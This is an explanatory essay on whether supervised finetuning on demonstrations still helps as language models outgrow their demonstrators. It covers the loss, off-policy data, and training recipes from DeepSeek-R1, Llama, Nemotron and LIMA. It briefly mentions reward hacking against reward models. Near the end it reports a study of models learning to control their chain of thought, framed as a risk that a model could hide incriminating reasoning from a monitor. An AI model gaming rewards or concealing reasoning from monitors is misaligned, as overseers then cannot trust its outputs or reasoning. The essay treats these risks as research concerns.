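# Whether finetuning on demonstrations keeps working as language models grow more capable

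## What finetuning by imitation is, and what it means for it to work

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example responses. A person or another model writes a good answer to a request, and the training raises the probability that the model would produce the same answer, which is imitation in a fairly literal sense. Developers usually apply SFT as the first step after a model's initial training. The method is easy to justify when whoever wrote the examples is better at the task than the model. On a growing number of tasks, the model is now better, and it is much less obvious how copying the examples should help it.

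### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train the model on very large collections of text, adjusting its parameters to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

A base model has learned a great deal, but it only continues documents. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook *RLHF Book*, gives an example. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since a list of quiz questions is a likely document. After SFT, the model answers that the capital is Paris. The fact was very probably already in the base model, and SFT added the habit of answering. Researchers call this elicitation,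 which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one.

SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining (the quantity that training tries to minimize), but with far less data and smaller updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is usually 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, according to RLHF Book. Developers also normally compute the loss only on the response, so the model reads the prompt but isn't trained to write prompts. Raschka, who writes about training language models, shows why this matters with a record of 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens. If the loss covered the whole record, about 95% of its terms would come from the prompt.

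### The loss, worked through

Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the demonstrated response. The loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. To compute it, feed the model the prompt and the demonstration up to some point, look up the probability it gives to the demonstrator's next token, and take the negative logarithm. Then average over the response. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

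Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.01.

| Probability of the demonstrated token, *p* | Cost, −log *p* | Push under the standard loss, 1 − *p* | Push under an alternative loss, *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The average loss is 1.80, and the unlikely token accounts for about 85% of the total. That figure somewhat overstates its influence, because training changes the parameters according to the slope of the loss, not its value. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) derives the slope with respect to the raw score that the model gives the demonstrated token, before it converts scores into probabilities, and finds that its size is 1 − *p*. By that measure, the unlikely token's share is about 62%.

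The standard loss pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. This helps when the model lacks some piece of knowledge that the token can teach it. But if the model is already better than the demonstrator, an unlikely token may be a mistake or a quirk of phrasing, and the loss still trains the model to imitate it.

Li and colleagues tested this by swapping the loss for one with a push of *p*(1 − *p*), which nearly ignores tokens to which the model gives a low probability. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (a small open model specialised in the subject) gave the demonstrated tokens an average probability of 0.81 before any finetuning. The standard loss raised its average score over five mathematics benchmarks from 20.2% to 22.7%, while the alternative raised it to 36.5% with the same demonstrations. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, a competition for strong school students,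 the standard loss lowered the score from 6.0% to 2.7%. The standard loss did better than the alternative on puzzles about letters drawn with text characters, where the demonstrated tokens started at an average probability of about 0.01. On medical reasoning, where the starting probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally. The mathematics models in the main comparison had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest systems. Still, the pattern suggests that the usual form of imitation suits a model that is weak in a subject better than one that is already strong in it.

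*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the demonstrator is a model, SFT is a sampled version of distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's output probabilities. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, the loss reaches its minimum when the student is a copy of the demonstrator, including its faults. Real finetuning stops well short of that minimum, and much of the disagreement about strong models is in effect about what training does to the student before that point.

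### Imitation and reward

The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. SFT gives the model every token of an answer someone else wrote, whereas RL usually gives it a single score for a whole response of its own. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two to ways of learning chess. SFT is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves occur in positions a novice seldom reaches, and RL is like playing alone and learning only who won. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SFT update equals an RL update in which reproducing the demonstration earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, except that SFT multiplies each success by 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's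 probability of producing the demonstration. A demonstration with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, which cancels the effect of its rarity, since plain RL would produce that answer and learn from it only about once in a hundred attempts. If the weight is removed from each token separately, the push becomes the *p*(1 − *p*) in the table's last column.

Training data are on-policy if they were just sampled from the current version of the model being trained, and off-policy otherwise. The distinction matters because the tokens a model has already written affect which ones it chooses next. Thinking Machines describes the resulting problem as compounding error, in which a student that makes a mistake the teacher never makes ends up in a context the demonstrations did not cover, and may then diverge further from the teacher.

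In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) suggests separating the source of the text from the source of the feedback. SFT combines outside text with feedback on every token, and RL combines the model's own text with sparse feedback. The two sources can be chosen independently. In on-policy distillation, for example, the student model generates the text and a teacher model grades each token.

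Off-model data are text written by a person or by a model other than the one being finetuned, which makes them a narrower category than off-policy data. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) adopt the term in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* because a student's rewrite of another model's answer is off-policy, yet in their experiments it damaged the student's abilities much less than a rewrite by a different model did. Prasanna, Xu and colleagues give a cleaner example in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* (2026). They had models answer requests under an instruction to talk like a pirate, then finetuned each model on its own answers with the instruction removed. The answers were off-policy, because the models would not normally write that way, but they were not off-model. The models kept their abilities on almost every test, except for an instruction-following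 test that penalises some features of pirate style.

Even on-policy data soon become off-policy during SFT. Thinking Machines finetuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own unaltered samples, which should teach it nothing, but its instruction-following score fell at every practical learning rate. The tentative explanation in their post is that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution by chance, so the first update shifts the model, and the remaining samples then come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

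### Who the demonstrator is

Suppose a developer wants a model to write mathematical proofs. Four kinds of author could write the examples, and whether imitation still works is a different question for each.

If a mathematician writes the proofs, they may contain an idea that the model would not have found. They may also skip routine steps that a trained reader can fill in. A model finetuned on them could learn to skip those steps too, even if it needs to write them out to get the next step right.

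If a weaker model writes the proofs, some will have gaps and errors. A strong student might reproduce the errors, or the examples might mainly show it what the task is, and it would then prove theorems at its own level. When a student ends up more accurate than the weaker model whose labels it trained on, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

Training on a stronger model's proofs raises the opposite worry, that the student cannot match them. Thinking Machines notes an earlier finding that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. For proofs, that would mean the student writes text that reads like a proof but has an argument that fails partway through.

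Finally, the demonstrations can come from the model itself. The developer samples many proofs, keeps those that pass some check, and finetunes the model on them. In lectures that accompany his book, Lambert describes a common version called rejection sampling, where the check is a reward model (a model that scores responses according to human preferences). Because no outside author sets a standard, the results depend heavily on the quality of the check and on whether the samples include any correct proofs.

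"Weaker" and "stronger" describe demonstrations relative to the model being trained on them. A file of proofs by good graduate students is a strong set of demonstrations for a small model and possibly a weak one for its successor. A developer who reuses that file across model generations is therefore running a different experiment each time, even though the data is the same.

### Three senses of "working"

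People who say that SFT works, or has stopped working, may mean any of three things by "works". The first is that it brings out ability, so that the finetuned model proves theorems as well as it can. The second is that it instils a behaviour, such as admitting to a gap in a proof instead of bluffing past it. The third is that the behaviour carries over to other tasks and lasts through later training, so that the model also admits to gaps in a legal argument and still does so after developers train it further on something else. Experiments regularly find one of these without another.

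De la Fuente and Conmy finetuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on worked mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model learned to box its answers to mathematics problems, but it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other prompts, such as factual questions or requests for gift advice. A developer who wanted it to box every answer would not have succeeded, though it is debatable whether this is a failure, since nothing in the examples indicated a general rule.

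Whether a finetuned behaviour lasts through further training is a separate question from whether it spreads to new situations. The same researchers took a released version of Qwen3-32B that others had finetuned on responses by Claude, Anthropic's model. That finetuning had made it commit fewer harmful acts in simulated scenarios. The researchers then finetuned it on Qwen3-32B's own answers to generic requests unrelated to the target behaviour. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, recovered from the dip that the earlier finetuning had caused, but at the worst point 88% of the improvement in behaviour had been lost. Judged on ability alone, the second round of finetuning would have looked like a clear success. The 88% figure comes from a single training run, so its exact value deserves little weight.

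Finetuning can also reduce a model's abilities. When Prasanna and colleagues finetuned Qwen models on another model's replies to everyday requests, the Qwen models picked up features of its style, and some of them then did much worse on mathematics problems. Finetuning can also weaken behaviour learned in earlier training. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, and its score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, while its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. This is not a direct test of imitation, because the documents were not demonstrations of how to respond and the lost behaviour had come from RL. But it shows that a new round of training can undo much of what a model learned earlier, even while teaching it what the developer intended.

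How aggressively a model is trained also affects the result. In a small study with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Nie found that mild SFT raised accuracy on school-level word problems from 44.8% to 51.2% and left general knowledge roughly unchanged. A deliberately aggressive run, with five passes through the data and a high learning rate, lowered accuracy on the word problems to 42.0% and damaged general knowledge as well. A bad result from SFT can therefore come from too much training, so one has to check the training recipe before blaming the demonstrator.

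There are roughly three views on whether finetuning on demonstrations keeps working as models grow more capable. One is that stronger models benefit more from demonstrations, because they already have the ability and a few examples are enough to bring it out. Another is that the demonstrator's ability limits the model's, so a model that faithfully imitates a weaker author becomes weaker itself. The third is mostly about safety. It holds that imitation is worth keeping even if it makes models somewhat less capable, because training a model to copy acceptable conduct encourages harmful shortcuts less than training it to maximise a score. These views differ on four questions that experiments can address: whether a model can surpass the demonstrators it learned from, whether demonstrations or rewards generalise better, whether imitating another author's text damages a capable model, and whether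 behaviour learned from demonstrations spreads to new situations and lasts through later training.

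## How demonstrations have been used across model generations

In 2022, people wrote most of the demonstrations used for SFT, but models now write most of them. SFT is also now usually one of several training stages, with RL or a related method after it. It is harder to say how much developers still rely on demonstrations, because they rely more on RL than before but also use far more demonstration data.

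### From annotators to the model's own samples

OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote answers to sample requests, and OpenAI finetuned the model on them. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which provided the scores for RL. Human raters preferred the resulting model to one trained with SFT alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-stage process that became standard. SFT gives the model a baseline from curated examples, and RL then moves it towards what people prefer. RL also needs less labelling, because nobody has to write a full answer to every prompt.

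Meta followed the same order with Llama 2 in 2023. Its researchers found that samples from the finetuned model were often about as good as the answers annotators wrote by hand, so they shifted more of the annotators' time from writing answers to comparing outputs. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write either, so comparisons may stay useful after demonstrations have stopped helping.

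By the next generation, the model itself was writing many of the demonstrations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used rejection sampling, in which the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt and a reward model picked the best one. Each round of training produced a stronger model, which then generated the answers for the next round. Meta also added synthetic data aimed at particular skills.

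The selection step keeps this from being circular. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and the selector always picks a correct solution when there is one. Ten attempts will include at least one correct solution about 89% of the time, and thirty almost always will. The demonstrations are then much better than the model's typical answer, even though the model wrote them itself. But a real reward model makes mistakes, and if the model solves a problem only 1% of the time, all thirty attempts will fail about 74% of the time.

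Quality was only part of the reason developers moved from human-written to synthetic demonstrations. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, attributes the growing use of synthetic SFT data to the shrinking supply of human-written data and the time and money that annotation takes. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) adds privacy restrictions and the need for expert knowledge. So developers would have had reason to replace annotators even if annotators still wrote better answers than models.

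### DeepSeek-R1 and the attempt to do without SFT

In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without an SFT stage. Guo and colleagues suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored during RL. They also argued that people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to reason well.

R1-Zero started from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and learned by RL on problems with checkable answers. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded each one for a correct result and for the right format. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely, weighting each answer by how many standard deviations its score was from the average. For example, ignoring format, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and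 each wrong one about −0.6.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's score, when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model began to write long chains of thought in which it checked its work and tried alternatives.

R1-Zero learned to reason partly by imitation, through its base model's pretraining. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data contained a good deal of mathematics and code, including many traces of people reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and RL then selected the good ones.

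R1-Zero also had obvious faults as a product. It mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek brought demonstrations back to fix these problems in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero to several thousand prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest using these as examples, and people checked the results. Humans were still shaping the demonstrations, but by editing them instead of writing them from scratch. Guo and colleagues say the main motive was user experience.

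DeepSeek followed this first round of SFT with a round of RL, then a second and much larger round of SFT, and finally more RL. It published scores for each stage.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | R1-Zero, RL only | R1 after first SFT | After first RL | After second SFT | After second RL (released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese school olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
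| GPQA, difficult science questions | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero and the model in the second column were trained separately from the same base model, so the second column does not show SFT damaging R1-Zero. If the scores are comparable, the first SFT round used a few thousand demonstrations to raise the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero made through thousands of steps of RL. Those demonstrations existed only because RL had already produced R1-Zero, so SFT was quickly passing on what RL had taken longer to find.

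The table gives some support to the worry that demonstrations limit exploration. R1-Zero, which had no SFT stage, scored higher than the released R1 on the Chinese olympiad problems and on GPQA. However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations, because R1's training differed in other ways. It included a reward for keeping to one language, which lowered performance slightly, and its first RL stage limited answers to 32,768 tokens, whereas R1-Zero's limit rose to 65,536 late in training.

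The second SFT round used 804,745 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning samples that DeepSeek generated with the model after its first RL stage and filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation, and many came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. The average example was over 5,000 tokens long, so people are unlikely to have written them all.

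Human demonstrations kept a larger role on tasks where no program could check the answer. Guo and colleagues used human annotation to create SFT data for such tasks and ran RL on them for only a few hundred steps. More training against a reward model could lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to score well without giving better answers.

DeepSeek also used R1's outputs as demonstrations for finetuning smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way performed better than one of the same size trained directly with RL. This is good evidence that demonstrations help when the demonstrator is much stronger than the student, but it has little bearing on a student that is already as good as its demonstrator.

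Other developers in 2025 kept SFT but tried to keep it from interfering with RL. Meta discarded a large share of its SFT data for Llama 4, mostly examples its models had labeled easy, and a larger share for the largest model. Meta said that too much SFT can constrain a model and restrict what it explores during RL. This is similar to DeepSeek's reason for leaving SFT out of R1-Zero, although Meta only reduced the amount.

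Alibaba prepared Qwen3 for RL with SFT on long chains of thought, from which it had removed guesswork and incomprehensible text. It then ran RL on reasoning problems, followed by a second round of SFT to teach the model to answer without visible reasoning when asked.

### The pipelines of 2026

Recipes from 2026 differ considerably in how much they rely on SFT. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small NVIDIA model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The model gets its basic ability in reasoning, conversation, instruction following, tool use and software engineering from SFT. The sample counts reported for each domain add up to roughly 26 million, more than 30 times as many as in R1's second SFT round.

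Other models generated nearly all of these samples. A much larger DeepSeek model produced the mathematical proofs, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the solutions to programming problems. When a programming problem came with tests, the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to correct code. For problems without tests, they generally chose longer chains of thought, assuming that length reflects more thorough analysis. Only about 4,000 of the samples were meant to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests.

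Most of the model's improvement in mathematics after pretraining seems to have come from SFT. After two later stages of RL, the model scored 89.9% on the 2025 AIME. The developers then used on-policy distillation, with the model's own post-SFT checkpoint as the mathematics teacher. This raised the score to 92.0%, which Yang and colleagues describe as a return to the teacher's level, and the released model scored 92.4%. The model had therefore nearly reached its final score on this test after SFT, and the developers used the SFT checkpoint to repair what appears to be damage from RL. For creative writing, by contrast, the teacher in the same distillation stage had gone through RL on human preferences, and the student's score on one benchmark rose from 40.6 to 71.0.

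Meta gave SFT a narrower purpose in a model meant to run on consumer hardware. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (Meta's Muse Glimmer team, 2026) lists the aims of SFT as task formatting, instruction following and reasoning style. The team trained for about one pass through each dataset, partly to keep the model's outputs varied, since RL needs different responses to choose between. They then used on-policy distillation, with the larger Muse Spark as the teacher, followed by RL. The team found that results after RL were consistently better with the distillation stage than without it.

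The SFT data combined human-written examples with examples from models, including Muse Spark. Some of Spark's recorded attempts reached their goal but included a bad tool call or a poor search, and the team left those parts out of the loss. The mistakes stayed in the context, so Glimmer trained on how the task continued after them without being trained to repeat them. This helps keep SFT from copying a demonstrator's faults along with its skill, but only when the developer can find those faults.

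The team also used SFT to teach Glimmer to share no more private information than a task requires. Muse Spark wrote demonstrations under detailed privacy instructions, and the team removed the instructions before training Glimmer on the results. This resembles the pirate experiment in the previous section, except that a different model wrote the demonstrations. The team threw out examples in which Spark shared too much, withheld necessary information or failed at the task. During RL, it then strengthened the behaviour by penalising oversharing and rewarding the sharing of necessary information.

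*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger system, whose bigger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with SFT and then RL. More than ten of these specialists then taught a single student model through on-policy distillation. The previous version had used RL on mixed tasks instead of this distillation. In V4, SFT mainly prepared the teachers, and the released model learned their skills largely from their feedback on its own writing.

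In his course slides *Q&A 3*, Lambert describes this way of training specialists and merging them as the emerging approach in the industry. He calls SFT the foundation and says RL then teaches the model a lot more, especially on harder problems. He thinks developers currently need both, but says they can still make great models mostly with SFT. Nemotron's mathematics scores fit the last point fairly well.

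### When the model is better than its possible demonstrators

A model can now be more capable than the people who write demonstrations for it. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and also reached gold-medal level on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. None of these were official entries. One of the paper's authors, a former gold medallist, marked the mathematics solutions, except for one that a language model graded. Even if the marking was somewhat generous, few annotators could write better proofs, and a company would struggle to hire enough of those who could.

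In most published recipes, developers have worked around this problem. They trained Nemotron and Muse Glimmer to imitate larger models, and Llama 3 and R1 to imitate selected samples from their own training runs. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to copy, so its demonstrations can only come from people, older models or the model's own samples.

R1's second SFT round, which included examples from the older DeepSeek-V3, gives a rough idea of how an older model's data affects a newer model. The score on general requests rose from 55.8% to 62.1%, and the score on a code-editing test rose from 25.6% to 44.8%. Accuracy on a test of short factual questions fell from 28.2% to 24.9%. The round also included 600,000 of the newer model's own reasoning samples and new software engineering data, so it is impossible to say how much of each change came from DeepSeek-V3's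 examples.

Closed laboratories often have the strongest models, so they would be the most informative about this case, but they disclose little about their SFT data. *Nature* published the R1 paper after peer review, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, calling it "a very welcome precedent". Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told the magazine that other firms should do the same. Even when a model's weights are released, its data may not be disclosed. NVIDIA's model card for DeepSeek-V4-Pro lists both the collection and the labelling of its training data as undisclosed.

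This gap skews the evidence, because developers who publish detailed recipes are often training small models on the outputs of larger ones, where imitation is easiest to defend. Their success with SFT may be weak evidence that it would work for a model more capable than every available demonstrator.

### Cost, rewards and demonstrations under other names

A shift towards RL need not mean that demonstrations have stopped working, because developers choose a training recipe to get a good model within a budget. RL has grown fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check the result. DeepSeek has since begun to extend RL to tasks that are hard to check. For V4, it had the model grade responses against written criteria, which it says took only a small set of human annotations. If graders of this kind keep improving, developers may use RL for more tasks simply because it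 has become practical.

Changes in the amount of SFT data are just as hard to interpret. Lambert observes that larger models tend to need less of it, or that much of it does not help them. A larger model may learn more from each example, in which case demonstrations are becoming more effective, or it may already do better than most of the examples, in which case they are becoming less useful. Either would lead a developer to cut the dataset, as Meta did with Llama 4.

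Deciding what counts as a demonstration is also difficult. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and SFT, with data chosen to build particular skills. Lambert says that midtraining and SFT are almost indistinguishable in some ways, since both give the model its first patterns of reasoning. The Muse Glimmer team put worked solutions and reasoning traces into midtraining, and later added examples of a model using tools to complete tasks. For most of pretraining, Glimmer also learned to match the next-token probabilities of Muse Spark, a stronger model, so it was imitating that model long before SFT began.

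## The view that stronger models learn more from demonstrations

People who think stronger models learn more from demonstrations believe that a model gets its abilities from pretraining, so a better base model has more abilities for the demonstrations to bring out. If finetuning still gives poor results, they look for problems in the demonstrations before blaming imitation as a method.

### A thousand examples

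In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) finetuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no RL. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

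Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of commercial chatbots. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RL from human feedback. The results were surprising at the time because the commercial developers had used far more data, but they are weak evidence of how LIMA would compare with a current product, since the chatbots were the versions available in April 2023. LIMA also did better than a model finetuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

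Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training a base model to behave as an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

The LIMA paper's best evidence may be a smaller experiment on conversation. Each of the 1,000 training examples had only one exchange, and in ten test conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. The researchers added 30 example dialogues and finetuned the base model again. It then failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Ten conversations is a small test, but 30 dialogues can't contain much of what a model needs to know to talk about arbitrary subjects, so most of that ability must already have been in the base model.

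The same approach worked less well for safety. The dataset included 13 examples of how to respond to toxic or malicious requests, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the harmful intent was only implied. The few examples seem to have taught it to refuse fairly obvious cases but not to recognise those where the intent was implied.

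### Whether more examples keep helping

If finetuning only teaches format, adding more examples should soon stop helping. Zhou and colleagues found some support for this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training it on up to 16 times as many examples did not make its answers more helpful, as graded by ChatGPT, but filtering the examples for quality did.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, got a different result on tasks with answers that can be marked right or wrong. They finetuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of one task at a time. Accuracy *P* grew with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

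$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. If *b* were 5, for example, every doubling of the dataset would multiply accuracy by about 1.15, whether it went from 100 examples to 200 or from 5,000 to 10,000. The gains continue, but each one costs twice as many examples as the last. In a later blog post, Raghavendra calls further SFT useful but notes that the data are expensive for the marginal improvement they bring.

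The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the superficial hypothesis would predict, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the dataset grew.

They then finetuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA dataset and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on questions that required combining several facts. But the result weakens LIMA's evidence that more data stops helping, because scores from a grader that rewards style will level off once the model has learned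 the style.

It is less clear that rising scores refute the hypothesis itself. A thousand worked problems could teach a model to reason better, or they could make it use more reliably what it already knew. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the matter by measuring how much information a model needs in order to do a task well. They define the complexity of a task *T* at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

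$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, a set of demonstrations to finetune on, or direct changes to the model's parameters. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, whose lengths give an upper bound.

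They measure the information in a demonstration by compressing it with the model's own predictions, so a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. This is the token's SFT loss in different units, so demonstrations the model could nearly have written itself contain very little new information.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Programs this short mostly supply a prompt with a few examples. This supports the first step of the argument, since the model could evidently solve most of the problems before anyone changed its weights.

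A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much larger ones did not substantially improve on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept Raghavendra's finding that further gains are possible after a few examples. Their version of the hypothesis requires only that a small amount of information be enough for high performance on many tasks. This version is easier to defend, but partly because they don't specify how small the amount or how high the performance must be.

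One result is hard to reconcile with a stronger version of this claim. The pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, scored at most 58.4%, even with programs of several gigabytes. After its developer's full post-training, the model reached 82.8%. That post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the gap, but calling all of the improvement a change of format still seems like a stretch.

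Finetuning can also add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. Its accuracy on questions that required reasoning one step beyond those events rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a version they had first finetuned on multi-step reasoning rose from 27% to 55% after the same kind of training. The model that already reasoned better made more use of the new examples.

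More examples of one task may not help with others. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of training dynamics, varied the supervised finetuning set for a 1-billion-parameter model from 50,000 to 400,000 examples. It reports that scores improved steadily on tasks like those in the training set, but fluctuated and sometimes fell on other tasks.

### What a better base model adds

Evidence that stronger models generalise better from demonstrations goes back at least to 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote existing language datasets as instructions, finetuned models of five sizes on about 40 of these tasks, and tested them on kinds of task left out of training. Finetuning lowered scores on the unseen tasks for models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, but raised them substantially for models of 68 and 137 billion.

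Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general. The threshold of 8 billion parameters applies to models of that period. The study also found that instruction tuning did little for tasks framed as completing a sentence, which a base model already does. This would be expected if demonstrations mainly show the model what the task is.

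Raghavendra and colleagues found that larger models did better with the same number of finetuning examples, and some of them improved faster as the number grew. These results count against the view that SFT is purely superficial and support the idea that stronger models learn more from it. The Olmo results also support this idea. With 545 bytes of adaptation, the 32-billion-parameter model scored above 67.6%, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model's best score with any program.

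If extra data helps larger models most, a developer might want to collect more of it, but Lambert finds that bigger models mostly need less. He cites the 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model he worked on, and interprets the pattern as bigger models needing fewer tokens per capability. Meta's decision to discard much of Llama 4's SFT data is consistent with this. Larger models can both gain more from extra data and need less of it, since a large model may reach a given score sooner and still have room to improve, while a general-purpose dataset contains many examples of things it already does well.

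Researchers have since extended the argument from chat to difficult reasoning. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) finetuned a model on 817 worked mathematics problems and report that it scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, two sets of competition problems. Earlier models finetuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed depends less on how hard the task is than on how much the model already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. They point out that developers now include far more mathematics in pretraining than they did a few years ago.

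To arrive at 817 examples, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of candidate problems and used capable reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, to discard the ones that were too easy. Worked solutions also often appear in pretraining and midtraining data, so a small SFT set doesn't mean the model learned from few demonstrations overall.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for a 1-billion-parameter model, a minimal set of examples teaching only the form of an answer was enough preparation for RL to improve the reasoning. The paper suggests that larger models may need even less preparation, but does not test this.

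Reasoning models are bad at following instructions about how to write their chain of thought. This ability matters for safety because a model that can control its reasoning text might hide incriminating thoughts from a monitor. Nishimura-Gasparian studied it in an April 2026 research note from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. For each of four open models, Nishimura-Gasparian edited the model's own reasoning to comply with an instruction, then finetuned the model on 240 of these examples.

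Compliance on a separate set of tests rose from an average of 2.9% to 8.8%. Nishimura-Gasparian takes this as a sign that the ability was latent, since so little training would be unlikely to teach a new skill. That seems plausible, but the models still failed more than 90% of the time, so a few hundred examples were far from enough to make the behaviour reliable. Larger models may have gained slightly more, but it's hard to tell with only four models.

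### Where the limit lies

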